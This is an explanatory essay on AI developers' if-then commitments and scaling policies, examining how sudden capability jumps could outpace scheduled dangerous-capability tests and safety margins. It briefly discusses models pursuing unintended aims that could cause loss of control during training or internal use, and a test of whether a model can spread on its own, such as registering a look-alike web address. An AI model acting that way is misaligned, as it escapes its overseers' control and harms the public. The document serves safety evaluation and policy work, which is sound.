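# Redesigning if-then commitments to hold up under discontinuous AI progress

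## What an if-then commitment is and how a sudden jump can defeat it

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to have specified safeguards in place if a future model turns out to have a named dangerous ability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back, or stops work on stronger ones, until they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, published the first detailed versions between late 2023 and mid-2024. Part of the appeal is that people can agree on the promise even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models soon would expect the promise to require safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models are decades away would expect it to require little beyond testing until then.

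The promise works only if the developer notices the ability in time. Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they have to train it and then test it. When ability grows gradually, they can see the danger approaching over successive tests. A jump is a gain in ability much larger than the recent trend predicts for the time or compute used, and it can take a model from harmless to dangerous between one test and the next. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed repairs ranging from more closely spaced tests to waiting periods that need no measurement.

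### One commitment, from test to response

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The example concerns the risk that a language model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and even fewer want to use it for harm. If a model made it available to anyone, many more people could attempt an attack.

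The "if" half needs a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. In the example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The primer's notes roughly define this as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant experience.

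A conclusive test of whether a model has this ability would have novices try to build a real weapon with its help, so nobody can run it. Developers can approximate it by having volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the model's part over a chat channel, which shows where novices get stuck and provides material for quick automated tests. The most common tests in 2024 were simpler sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Failure on an easy quiz is reassuring because a model that fails is probably far from being able to coach a novice through the whole job, but a pass leaves it largely unclear whether the model could do so.

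The "then" half requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Security matters as much as refusals because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

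Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, contained a commitment of the same form. Its threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would first try interim measures of equal strength, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If it could not put those in place, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was ready. If its testers could not show that a model was well short of the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

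METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals, had already listed the parts of such a policy in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* has five components:

- limits: the observations about dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections: the safeguards that contain the risk at present;
- evaluation: the procedure for catching early warning signs promptly;
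- response: the readiness to pause if abilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up;
- accountability: the means by which outsiders can check that the developer kept its word, and by which changes to the policy happen in the open.

In the weapons example, the limit is the ability to coach a novice, and the protections are reliable refusals and secure weights. A company can write both down well in advance. But evaluation and response have to happen on time, and a sudden jump in capabilities can make them too late.

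### How common such commitments are

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. The commitments have had some effect. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

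Of the twelve policies, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median score. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and the newest, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

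Legislators have also adopted the idea of thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice are expected to set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

### Trigger, margin and overshoot

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for clear proof that a model has crossed the threshold will start too late. Developers therefore try to act early, which they can do by setting the trigger (the test result that sets off the required response) below the threshold. The gap between the two is the safety margin, which companies usually call a safety buffer.

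The usual measure of that gap is effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the raw count understates progress. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute has risen by a factor of K when performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have from training the baseline model with K times the compute. If a new method achieves with the same number of operations what used to take three times as many, effective compute triples.

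Anthropic's definition of the scale covers only a model fresh from pretraining, the long initial phase of training, so it leaves out what fine-tuning and better prompting add later. Anthropic had no metric for those gains and counted them in calendar time. Some frameworks use the term more broadly, for any activity that makes models more capable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and use capability thresholds for decisions such as a pause.

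Overshoot is how far a model has passed the trigger by the time the developer notices and acts. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of effective compute and the developer sets the trigger at 2, which gives a fivefold margin. It tests the model each time effective compute doubles. A model just short of the trigger at one test will be close to 4 units at the next. Training continues while staff score the results and managers decide what to do, and the model reaches 6 units before they stop it. The overshoot is threefold, which is within the margin, so the model is still below the threshold.

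If effective compute grows by a factor *k* between tests and by a further factor *g* before the developer acts, the overshoot can reach *k* × *g*. The commitment holds only while that product stays below the margin. If a single change of method multiplies effective compute by eight when the schedule allowed for two, the model will be near 16 at the next test, well past the threshold, and the safeguards will still be unbuilt.

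A wider margin would protect against a bigger jump, but it would also impose costly safeguards on models that would have been harmless without them. METR recognized from the start that the tests have to catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. In 2023, nobody could promise tests that did both.

### What a jump takes away

An if-then commitment needs a warning sign that comes before the danger, a test that detects that sign, and time afterwards to put the safeguards in place.

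The warning is supposed to come from precursor abilities, weaker skills that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that nothing guarantees this order. A third factor, such as a breakthrough in method, could raise the precursor and the dangerous ability together. The model in the weapons example would then go from failing the biology quiz to coaching a novice competently, with no period when it could pass only the quiz.

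Even if a precursor does come first, the developer may miss it, either because the gap between precursor and danger is smaller than the interval between tests or because the tests are too easy. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that simple quizzes reassure only as long as models do badly on them. After a jump, the model passes them all, and the developer learns little except that it needs harder tests. Karnofsky suggests designing "limit evals" in advance, which are the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model does well on one of these, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability. Limit evals are a sensible backstop, but they are slow and expensive to run, which is a problem after a sudden jump,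 when the developer would need them.

Safeguards also take time to put in place. In 2025, Anthropic expected that protecting model weights against criminals and terrorists would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security and related tasks. When the Carnegie Endowment published its primer, getting models to reliably refuse harmful requests was an open research problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. A developer whose new model has already crossed the threshold can take only the measures available that week, which mostly means not releasing the model and restricting access to it.

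Whether that is enough depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it can be enough for misuse by people, because a company that tests thoroughly after a sudden gain can still decline to release the model, provided nobody steals the weights. But a model that pursues aims its developers never intended could already cause a loss of control while it is being trained or used inside the company, so a test at the end of training would come too late. The bioweapons example is in this respect the easier case for an if-then commitment.

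### Four kinds of jump

Jumps can happen at different points in a model's life, and a repair that deals with one kind may do nothing about another.

In a jump between generations, a new model is far more capable than its predecessor. The developer has tested the old model thoroughly and found it well below the threshold, but those results do not show what the next model, already being trained with a better architecture or method, will be able to do. Testing the new model before release can still prevent misuse, but safeguards that take a year to build will not be ready in time.

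A jump can also happen during a training run. In a large run, developers can save and test intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the company's containment measures, the precautions required just to possess such a model. If the gain arrives between two checkpoints, the company already holds weights it had promised not to hold without stronger security, and rules about release do not help because the model has not been released.

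A model can gain ability after training without any change to its weights. The clearest example in Barnett and Thiergart is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, it exploited 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first test would not have set off a trigger at 50 percent, even though the model could pass that level with better scaffolding.

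Developers had anticipated gains like this. METR's 2023 text counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as forms of "scaling". Anthropic's first policy defined its threshold to include any ability that further work could produce for less than 1 percent of the training cost. But that covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, and Naptime's scaffolding was new. Such gains may also come after customers already have the model, and if the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

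The remaining kind is a lasting speed-up, in which no single step is large but the steps come faster and faster. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson's model had AI going from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

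Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), draws the same distinction more formally. It assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems began to do much of the research themselves, progress could be smooth relative to those inputs and still be abrupt in calendar time. Tests spaced by effective compute would still happen at the right points, and the warning might still be readable. But there would be fewer weeks between the warning and the danger, and the people who build safeguards and judge test results would work no faster than before.

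A model can cross a practical danger line quickly even when its underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a novice who follows a model's advice must get 100 steps right, and one error ruins the work. If the advice is wrong at 4 percent of steps, independently each time, the novice succeeds in fewer than 2 attempts in 100. If the error rate halves to 2 percent, the novice succeeds in 13 in 100, which is already above Karnofsky's 10 percent line. Two more halvings raise that to 61 in 100. These numbers are only an illustration, because real laboratory work allows retries and not every error ruins it. But a developer that recorded only whether novices finished would see almost no change until a single halving took the model over the line, whereas tracking errors per step would show steady improvement throughout.

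## Since 2023: testing at set intervals of compute, with a safety margin

Developers first tried to keep up with model progress by testing on a schedule. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities at fixed steps of effective compute. Anthropic also planned to set its triggers low enough that no model could go from a clean result to the danger level between tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own schedules by May 2024. These designs rest on a few numbers, so we can calculate how large a jump they would survive, and it is much smaller than the margins suggest.

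### Anthropic's first timetable

Anthropic expected some overshoot. Companies train models in discrete sizes, so a new model may go well past the point its makers aimed for. Testing a model partway through training takes extra work, and a serious test is slow because the testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first.

The company therefore planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and aimed to set its triggers a factor of six in effective compute below the abilities that worried it. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would be at most four times past it at the next, still below the danger level. The remaining factor of 1.5 was meant to let training continue safely while staff ran the tests.

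Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning, prompting and new tools. Staff could test in stages, for example by starting with a multiple-choice quiz and running a more thorough test only if the model did well. They also had to guard against false negatives, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can fail a test that it has the knowledge to pass. Before each training run, staff would forecast what the new model could do, including the chance that it would need the next level of safeguards. The forecast was meant to inform executives and the board and was not binding.

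Tests in the middle of a training run were the least certain part. A checkpoint has not yet had the later fine-tuning that brings out a model's abilities, and its performance may not rise in line with the compute spent, so tests can underestimate it. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning on checkpoints before testing them, and relied on the safety margin to cover what the tests missed. It also suggested that more dangerous levels might require a test at every doubling of compute, or a wider margin.

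### The intervals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough condition addresses jumps more directly than anything in Anthropic's timetable, because a new method would trigger a test however little compute it used. But staff have to recognise the breakthrough, which is probably easier with a new architecture than with many small improvements.

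OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical margin. If staff expected a model to reach a high level of risk, the company would tighten its security by the time the model got there. In one of its worked scenarios, the testing team discovers a much more effective way of prompting, redoes its estimates, and projects that a new model will reach the critical level for hacking within six months. The projection alone starts the response. Like a margin, a forecast gives the company time to respond, provided that the trend behind it holds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger TheZvi thought the biggest danger was that OpenAI would fail to anticipate what was coming exactly when something discontinuous happened.

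Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had the widest interval. The company said it was "aiming to" test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, which is weaker than a commitment. It roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. A model that passed its early warning tests might reach the danger level before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would pass these tests before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of that level. The testing interval therefore equaled the smallest safety margin the company would accept. The company has since revised the framework three times, most recently in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

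### How large a jump a margin can absorb

The overshoot calculation needs one more factor to account for a jump. The example below is hypothetical, and no company has published it as a rule.

As before, *k* is the growth in effective compute between tests and *g* the further growth before the developer acts. Let *J* be the factor by which a jump multiplies effective compute, and *m* the margin. In the worst case, the jump comes just before a test is due, and the model ends up *k* × *g* × *J* past the trigger. It is still no further than the danger level only if

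*k* × *g* × *J* ≤ *m*.

Anthropic's first timetable had *k* = 4 and *m* = 6. If training stops during the test (*g* = 1), the design can absorb a jump of up to 1.5. But Anthropic had already set that 1.5 aside for growth during testing, and if training uses it all, no room is left for a jump. Testing at every doubling instead would raise the limit to 3. Continuous testing with instant results would raise it to 6, and no timetable can do better, because a jump larger than the margin takes the model from below the trigger to beyond the danger level. Google DeepMind's first design had no room for any jump in the worst case, unless its warning tests went off earlier than the minimum it had set.

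Testing at shorter intervals of compute therefore works well when capabilities grow fast but steadily. It also recovers some of the safety margin that widely spaced tests use up, but beyond that, only a larger margin helps against a large jump.

Effective compute can grow a lot during a test. Suppose a 90-day training run accumulates compute at an even pace and ends with ten times the effective compute of the last tested model. The run passes the 4x mark on day 36. Anthropic later allowed about a month for a thorough test and the resulting decision. If training continues for those 30 days, the model reaches 7.3 times its predecessor's effective compute. If the predecessor had only just missed the trigger, the new model would exceed a sixfold safety margin even without a sudden jump in capability. A company can avoid this by pausing the run while it tests or by starting the test earlier.

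### Whether a better margin is enough

Vaniver, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, objected to the timetable's assumption that a company can either predict dangerous abilities or find them by testing before release. A test can show that an ability is present but never that it is absent. Vaniver thought that abilities might appear suddenly and unpredictably, and was not convinced that 4x steps in compute were small enough to deal with this.

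Before a new model is tested, nobody knows which safety level it belongs to, and it is convenient to assume the lower one. If the test then shows that the model could help with a catastrophic attack, the company has been protecting it with only the lower level's weaker security. Even the pause could do harm, since thieves might hear about it and learn that the model is worth stealing.

A reader replied that a company looking specifically for signs of a dangerous ability should notice them before the ability arrives, and the solution was to build safety margins into the tests. Vaniver asked how likely the company was to notice them in time. The reader answered that more sensitive tests could raise the probability about as high as anyone liked, so this was an engineering problem and did not undermine the core assumption.

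The reply seems right for steady growth. A more sensitive test goes off at a lower level of ability, which amounts to a larger *m*, and the company can choose *m*, *k* and, to a large extent, *g*. But it cannot choose *J*, and if it cannot put an upper limit on *J*, it cannot know how sensitive the test must be. A test so sensitive that it goes off for every model cannot distinguish between them. Extra sensitivity also helps only if there is an early sign to detect, and there is none if a change of method makes the warning sign and the dangerous ability appear at the same time, as Barnett and Thiergart feared.

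Vaniver accepted that margins help, but pointed out that some model will still be the first to cross the threshold, and that it would be safer if this happened at a company that already had the stronger security. If Anthropic's researchers thought the next fourfold increase in compute had a 10 percent chance of setting off the trigger, it is not obvious whether they should go ahead. Anthropic's first policy provided for such a forecast before each training run, but set no probability at which the plan would change.

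### What closer tests and wider margins cost

The faster progress is, the more often a company reaches the next step. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives a simple example, using round numbers to explain a definition. If compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow about 81x. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had actually grown by an average of about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, from 4.2x more compute, 2.8x better algorithms and 3x from improvements made after training. The 3x figure was an informal guess.

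The table gives the number of months between tests at each of these rates, assuming steady growth.

| Test after each rise of | At 9x a year | At 35x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 4x | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2x | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1.25x | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A company that tested at every 1.25x increase would run about ten rounds a year at ninefold annual growth and about twenty at 81-fold. If a thorough round takes a month, the testers would have little break between rounds at the slower rate, and at the faster rate they would have to start a new round before finishing the last.

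Effective compute also keeps growing during a test, which uses up some of the margin. Over a month-long test, it grows 1.2-fold at the slower rate and 1.44-fold at the faster one. With Anthropic's original interval and margin, the largest jump the design could absorb would fall from 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold at the slower rate and 1.04-fold at the faster one. So if AI began to speed up AI research, the timetable would lose most of its small tolerance for jumps just when jumps were probably becoming more likely.

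A wider margin requires costly safeguards earlier. The margin would have to be 32x to absorb an eightfold jump, assuming tests at every 4x increase in compute and no growth during testing. At ninefold annual growth, a model would reach the trigger about 19 months before steady progress took it to the danger level, compared with about 10 months for a sixfold margin. A company would find those extra nine months of safeguards or delay hard to sustain if its rivals kept narrower margins.

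### Quick tests and thorough ones

One way to save money is to run a cheap test on checkpoints often and reserve thorough tests for models that do well on it. In May 2024, after about eight months under its policy, Anthropic described the trade-off between quick but unrealistic question sets and slow trials with human volunteers. Tasks in which the model acts on its own are also informative, but engineers have to build a realistic, secure environment for each one. Anthropic hoped to develop question sets that approximated complex tasks well enough for a high score to trigger a longer round of testing.

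On paper, this arrangement works well. Suppose that quick tests run at every 1.25x increase in compute, a thorough test takes a month, and compute grows ninefold a year, or about 1.2x a month. Ordinary overshoot is then 1.25 × 1.2, or 1.5x, so a sixfold margin can absorb a fourfold jump. With thorough tests alone at every 4x, the same margin could absorb a jump of only 1.25x. The arrangement therefore provides most of the benefit of frequent testing without requiring ten thorough rounds a year.

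All of this depends on the quick test triggering when it should, at a known distance from the danger. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee explained how the company built in that distance. The full test of whether a model can spread on its own might include registering a web address that looks like a misspelling of Anthropic's. The warning version omits that step because the supply of good misspellings is limited. A model that fails the easier version would also fail the full one. This puts the trigger on the safe side of the threshold, but it doesn't establish whether the gap is 6x of effective compute or 1.5x.

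Small tests are also noisy. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) pointed out that Anthropic's early suite for autonomous abilities had five tasks, while the threshold was 50 percent success on a much wider range of such tasks. If the five were a fair sample of that range, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would pass two or fewer of them half the time. Allowing several attempts per task makes the test more cautious, but it is hard to say how much more.

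Precision may matter less for catching a jump. If a checkpoint suddenly passes every quick test, the developer at least knows to stop and investigate, and will find out much sooner by testing every few weeks than every seven months. Quick tests on checkpoints seem worth having for that reason alone. However, they cannot show how far past the danger level the model has gone, and by the time it passes them all, the safety margin may be used up.

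### How the timetable loosened

Anthropic revised its timetable in October 2024. It kept the 4x step, but now used it in a quick preliminary check that decided whether a model needed thorough testing. It also raised the other limit, on how much fine-tuning and similar improvement could accumulate before a thorough test, from three months' worth to six. The company had found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. That is a fair reason, since testing twice as often gains little if the test cannot detect the ability. The company's experience also supports the view that staff time limits how often a company can test.

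The same revision removed the sixfold margin, which had only ever been an aim. Anthropic wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed. Instead of using a number, staff would argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and informally forecast how it would perform by the next round of testing. If a company cannot measure *m*, it cannot check whether the overshoot condition holds.

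Anthropic guessed that improvements after training were worth 3x a year, which comes to 1.3x over three months and 1.7x over six. At that rate, a new model just short of both limits, with four times the pretraining compute and six months of improvements, would be 6.9x ahead of the last one tested. Under the old three-month rule, it would have been 5.3x ahead, which was within the old margin.

The new policy was also more open about jumps, but it excluded them. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They included some headroom for later improvements, but admitted that these were very difficult to estimate. A footnote allowed closer spacing where it would help most, when a model was only just below a threshold. The executive responsible for the policy could then limit further training to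 less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also acknowledges some lapses in the policy's first year. Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late, and in some tests it did not use standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk minimal because it had used the extra days to improve the tests and the models were still far enough from the thresholds.

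The three-day delay hardly matters, because even at 35x a year, effective compute grows by only about 3 percent in that time. Weak prompting is the more serious lapse, because it makes a model look further from the threshold than it is and so reduces the safety margin without anyone noticing. An Anthropic employee commenting on Stein-Perlman's post conceded that the company had fallen significantly short in drawing out the model's abilities, but said the model was far enough from the thresholds that it was unlikely to have crossed them. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds.

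Stein-Perlman had two complaints about the new timetable. The first was that Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, without saying how often. If it checked every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find no test due, and not check again until seven and a half. The Anthropic employee replied that the policy did mean a thorough test at least every six months, and Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention. The second complaint, which is more relevant to jumps, was that a clean result from the last six months would not be enough once models were closer to danger and progress was faster. Stein-Perlman thought the interval was fine for now, but that companies should by then test the final model before releasing it. But a test that holds up a release gives the company a reason to rush the test.

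Anthropic still had the rule of 4x or six months in May 2025. Under the policy in force since July 2026, it promises to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. It must also produce an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies if it decides that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research than earlier ones, and in that case it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that judgement, so a jump in capability that nobody there has noticed does not trigger the deadline.

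## How large the jumps in AI capability have been

The first testing timetables at Anthropic and Google DeepMind left little or no room for a jump in capability. How much that matters depends on how large jumps tend to be, which researchers have argued about since 2022. The best-measured jump so far, which came with an Anthropic model from April 2026, was probably too large for either timetable.

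### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an ability as "emergent" if small language models lack it, large ones have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then climbed steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a test that finds none in a model doesn't show how close they are.

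Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rules had created most of these leaps. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, recounts the dispute. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, most of the apparent leaps came from multiple-choice questions or exact-match scoring, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right.

The earlier example of a novice who needed 100 correct steps worked the same way. In a shorter version, a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. The table shows the results for models of increasing skill, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

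| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one hardly moves until the model gets about 70 percent of steps right. A developer that tested only the 60 percent and 95 percent models would think the skill had appeared suddenly. Small tests can also hide progress. In twenty attempts, the 70 percent model would more likely than not fail every time, and so look no better than the 50 percent model. In a thousand attempts, it would succeed about 28 times, while the 50 percent model would succeed about once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores with partial credit gave smoother and more predictable trends, even on individual tasks.

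This is useful to testers, but an attacker still needs all ten steps. Google DeepMind's plan raises a similar objection, that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters and that researchers may find the smooth alternative only after being surprised. A developer can use partial credit as an early warning only if it already knows the steps.

Later forecasting work did better with averages than with single skills. According to Google DeepMind's review, Owen (2024) could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for models with ten times the compute, but often could not predict individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) accurately predicted abilities that Wei's team had called emergent. They thought these abilities had seemed to jump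 partly because the data were sparse, since a smooth curve can look like a step when only five models cover many orders of magnitude.

These results weaken the claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle. But they are less useful to a company deciding whether to continue a training run. An error of 20 points is large if the trigger is a 50 percent success rate, and Ruan's team studied abilities that people already knew to look for.

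### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan assumes smooth progress partly because, when thousands of researchers try to improve something, the work splits into many subproblems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they can substitute for one another, good and bad luck tend to average out. In both cases, the plan argues, overall progress is smoother than progress on individual subproblems.

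The plan checks this against a historical search by Grace and colleagues (2021), who looked for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. They found several cases where a single advance equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because they had searched extensively for such cases, Grace concluded that the base rate was fairly low. Grace also did not find the arguments for treating AI differently compelling. The plan doesn't turn these findings into a figure a company could use to set a margin.

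This may also be the wrong base rate, because it applies to things that people were working hard to improve. AI companies are trying to improve general ability, but presumably not the ability to coach a novice through making a weapon, which would come as a by-product. The averaging argument gives less reason to expect a by-product to improve smoothly.

The plan's evidence from AI itself is more direct. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. The plan reports only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent. One was GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, and another was GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a test from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Both gains came with roughly ten times the training compute or more. A developer testing at every fourfold increase would have tested the model once or twice along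 the way, so these gains may not have been sudden. But going from chance to above 90 percent within a tenfold increase in compute is still uncomfortably fast for a company with a sixfold margin.

The authors can tolerate some surprises if they are moderate, rare and confined to a narrow skill. If a model suddenly becomes very good at one thing, its other weaknesses will probably keep it from carrying out a complex plan. If progress became completely unpredictable, they think adequate protection would be unaffordable.

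They also considered specific ways a jump might happen and found threshold effects the most convincing. For example, a model might reach a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks several abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, is a precedent because it helps only above a certain model size. Even so, average performance with this method rises smoothly with size. Since many technologies have thresholds and large jumps are still rare, the authors expect the effect to be small.

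Two of the plan's other caveats seem more serious for if-then commitments. Most academic studies vary model size but keep the scaffolding fixed, so their smooth curves leave out gains like the one from Naptime. A radically different training technique would probably follow its own curve, which could start well above the old one. The plan called this unlikely but did not rule it out, and by then the industry was already partway through such a change.

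### The arrival of reasoning models

In late 2024, companies began releasing reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Two broad measures cover this period. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert.

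Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to these two measures and two others, and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Several changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) and more computation per answer, so the data are not enough to isolate the cause.

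Scores published by Epoch AI give a rough estimate of the jump. In late May 2024, the leading model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 132.3 points. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 that December, a gain of ten points in under seven months. Epoch AI puts the pace of improvement at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. o1 therefore arrived about eight months ahead of the old trend, but only about a month ahead of the new one. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the choice of trend affects the estimate much more. A company setting its margin in early 2024 would have known only the old trend.

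The following year had no very large jumps. Some people had expected scaling up reinforcement learning to bring another, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but ryan_greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this did not happen. The time horizon did grow faster, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with about every 185 in 2024. This is decent evidence for Google DeepMind's view, since companies were pushing a new method hard and mostly got faster growth rather than a jump.

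### Trouble with the ruler

By early 2026, it was getting hard to say what the time horizon trend was. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the set of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, this already felt much too conservative to Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 equals nearly four months of progress on the 89-day trend, which makes Opus 4.6 only slightly early, but about eight months on the 196-day trend. The 95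 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so there may have been hardly any gain.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the test was running out of hard tasks. Above that point, a large jump might not show in the results.

Comparing the sizes of gains also requires a unit that means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree of temperature does. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has such a unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, where tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going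 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in ability in the easier range could look like a large jump.

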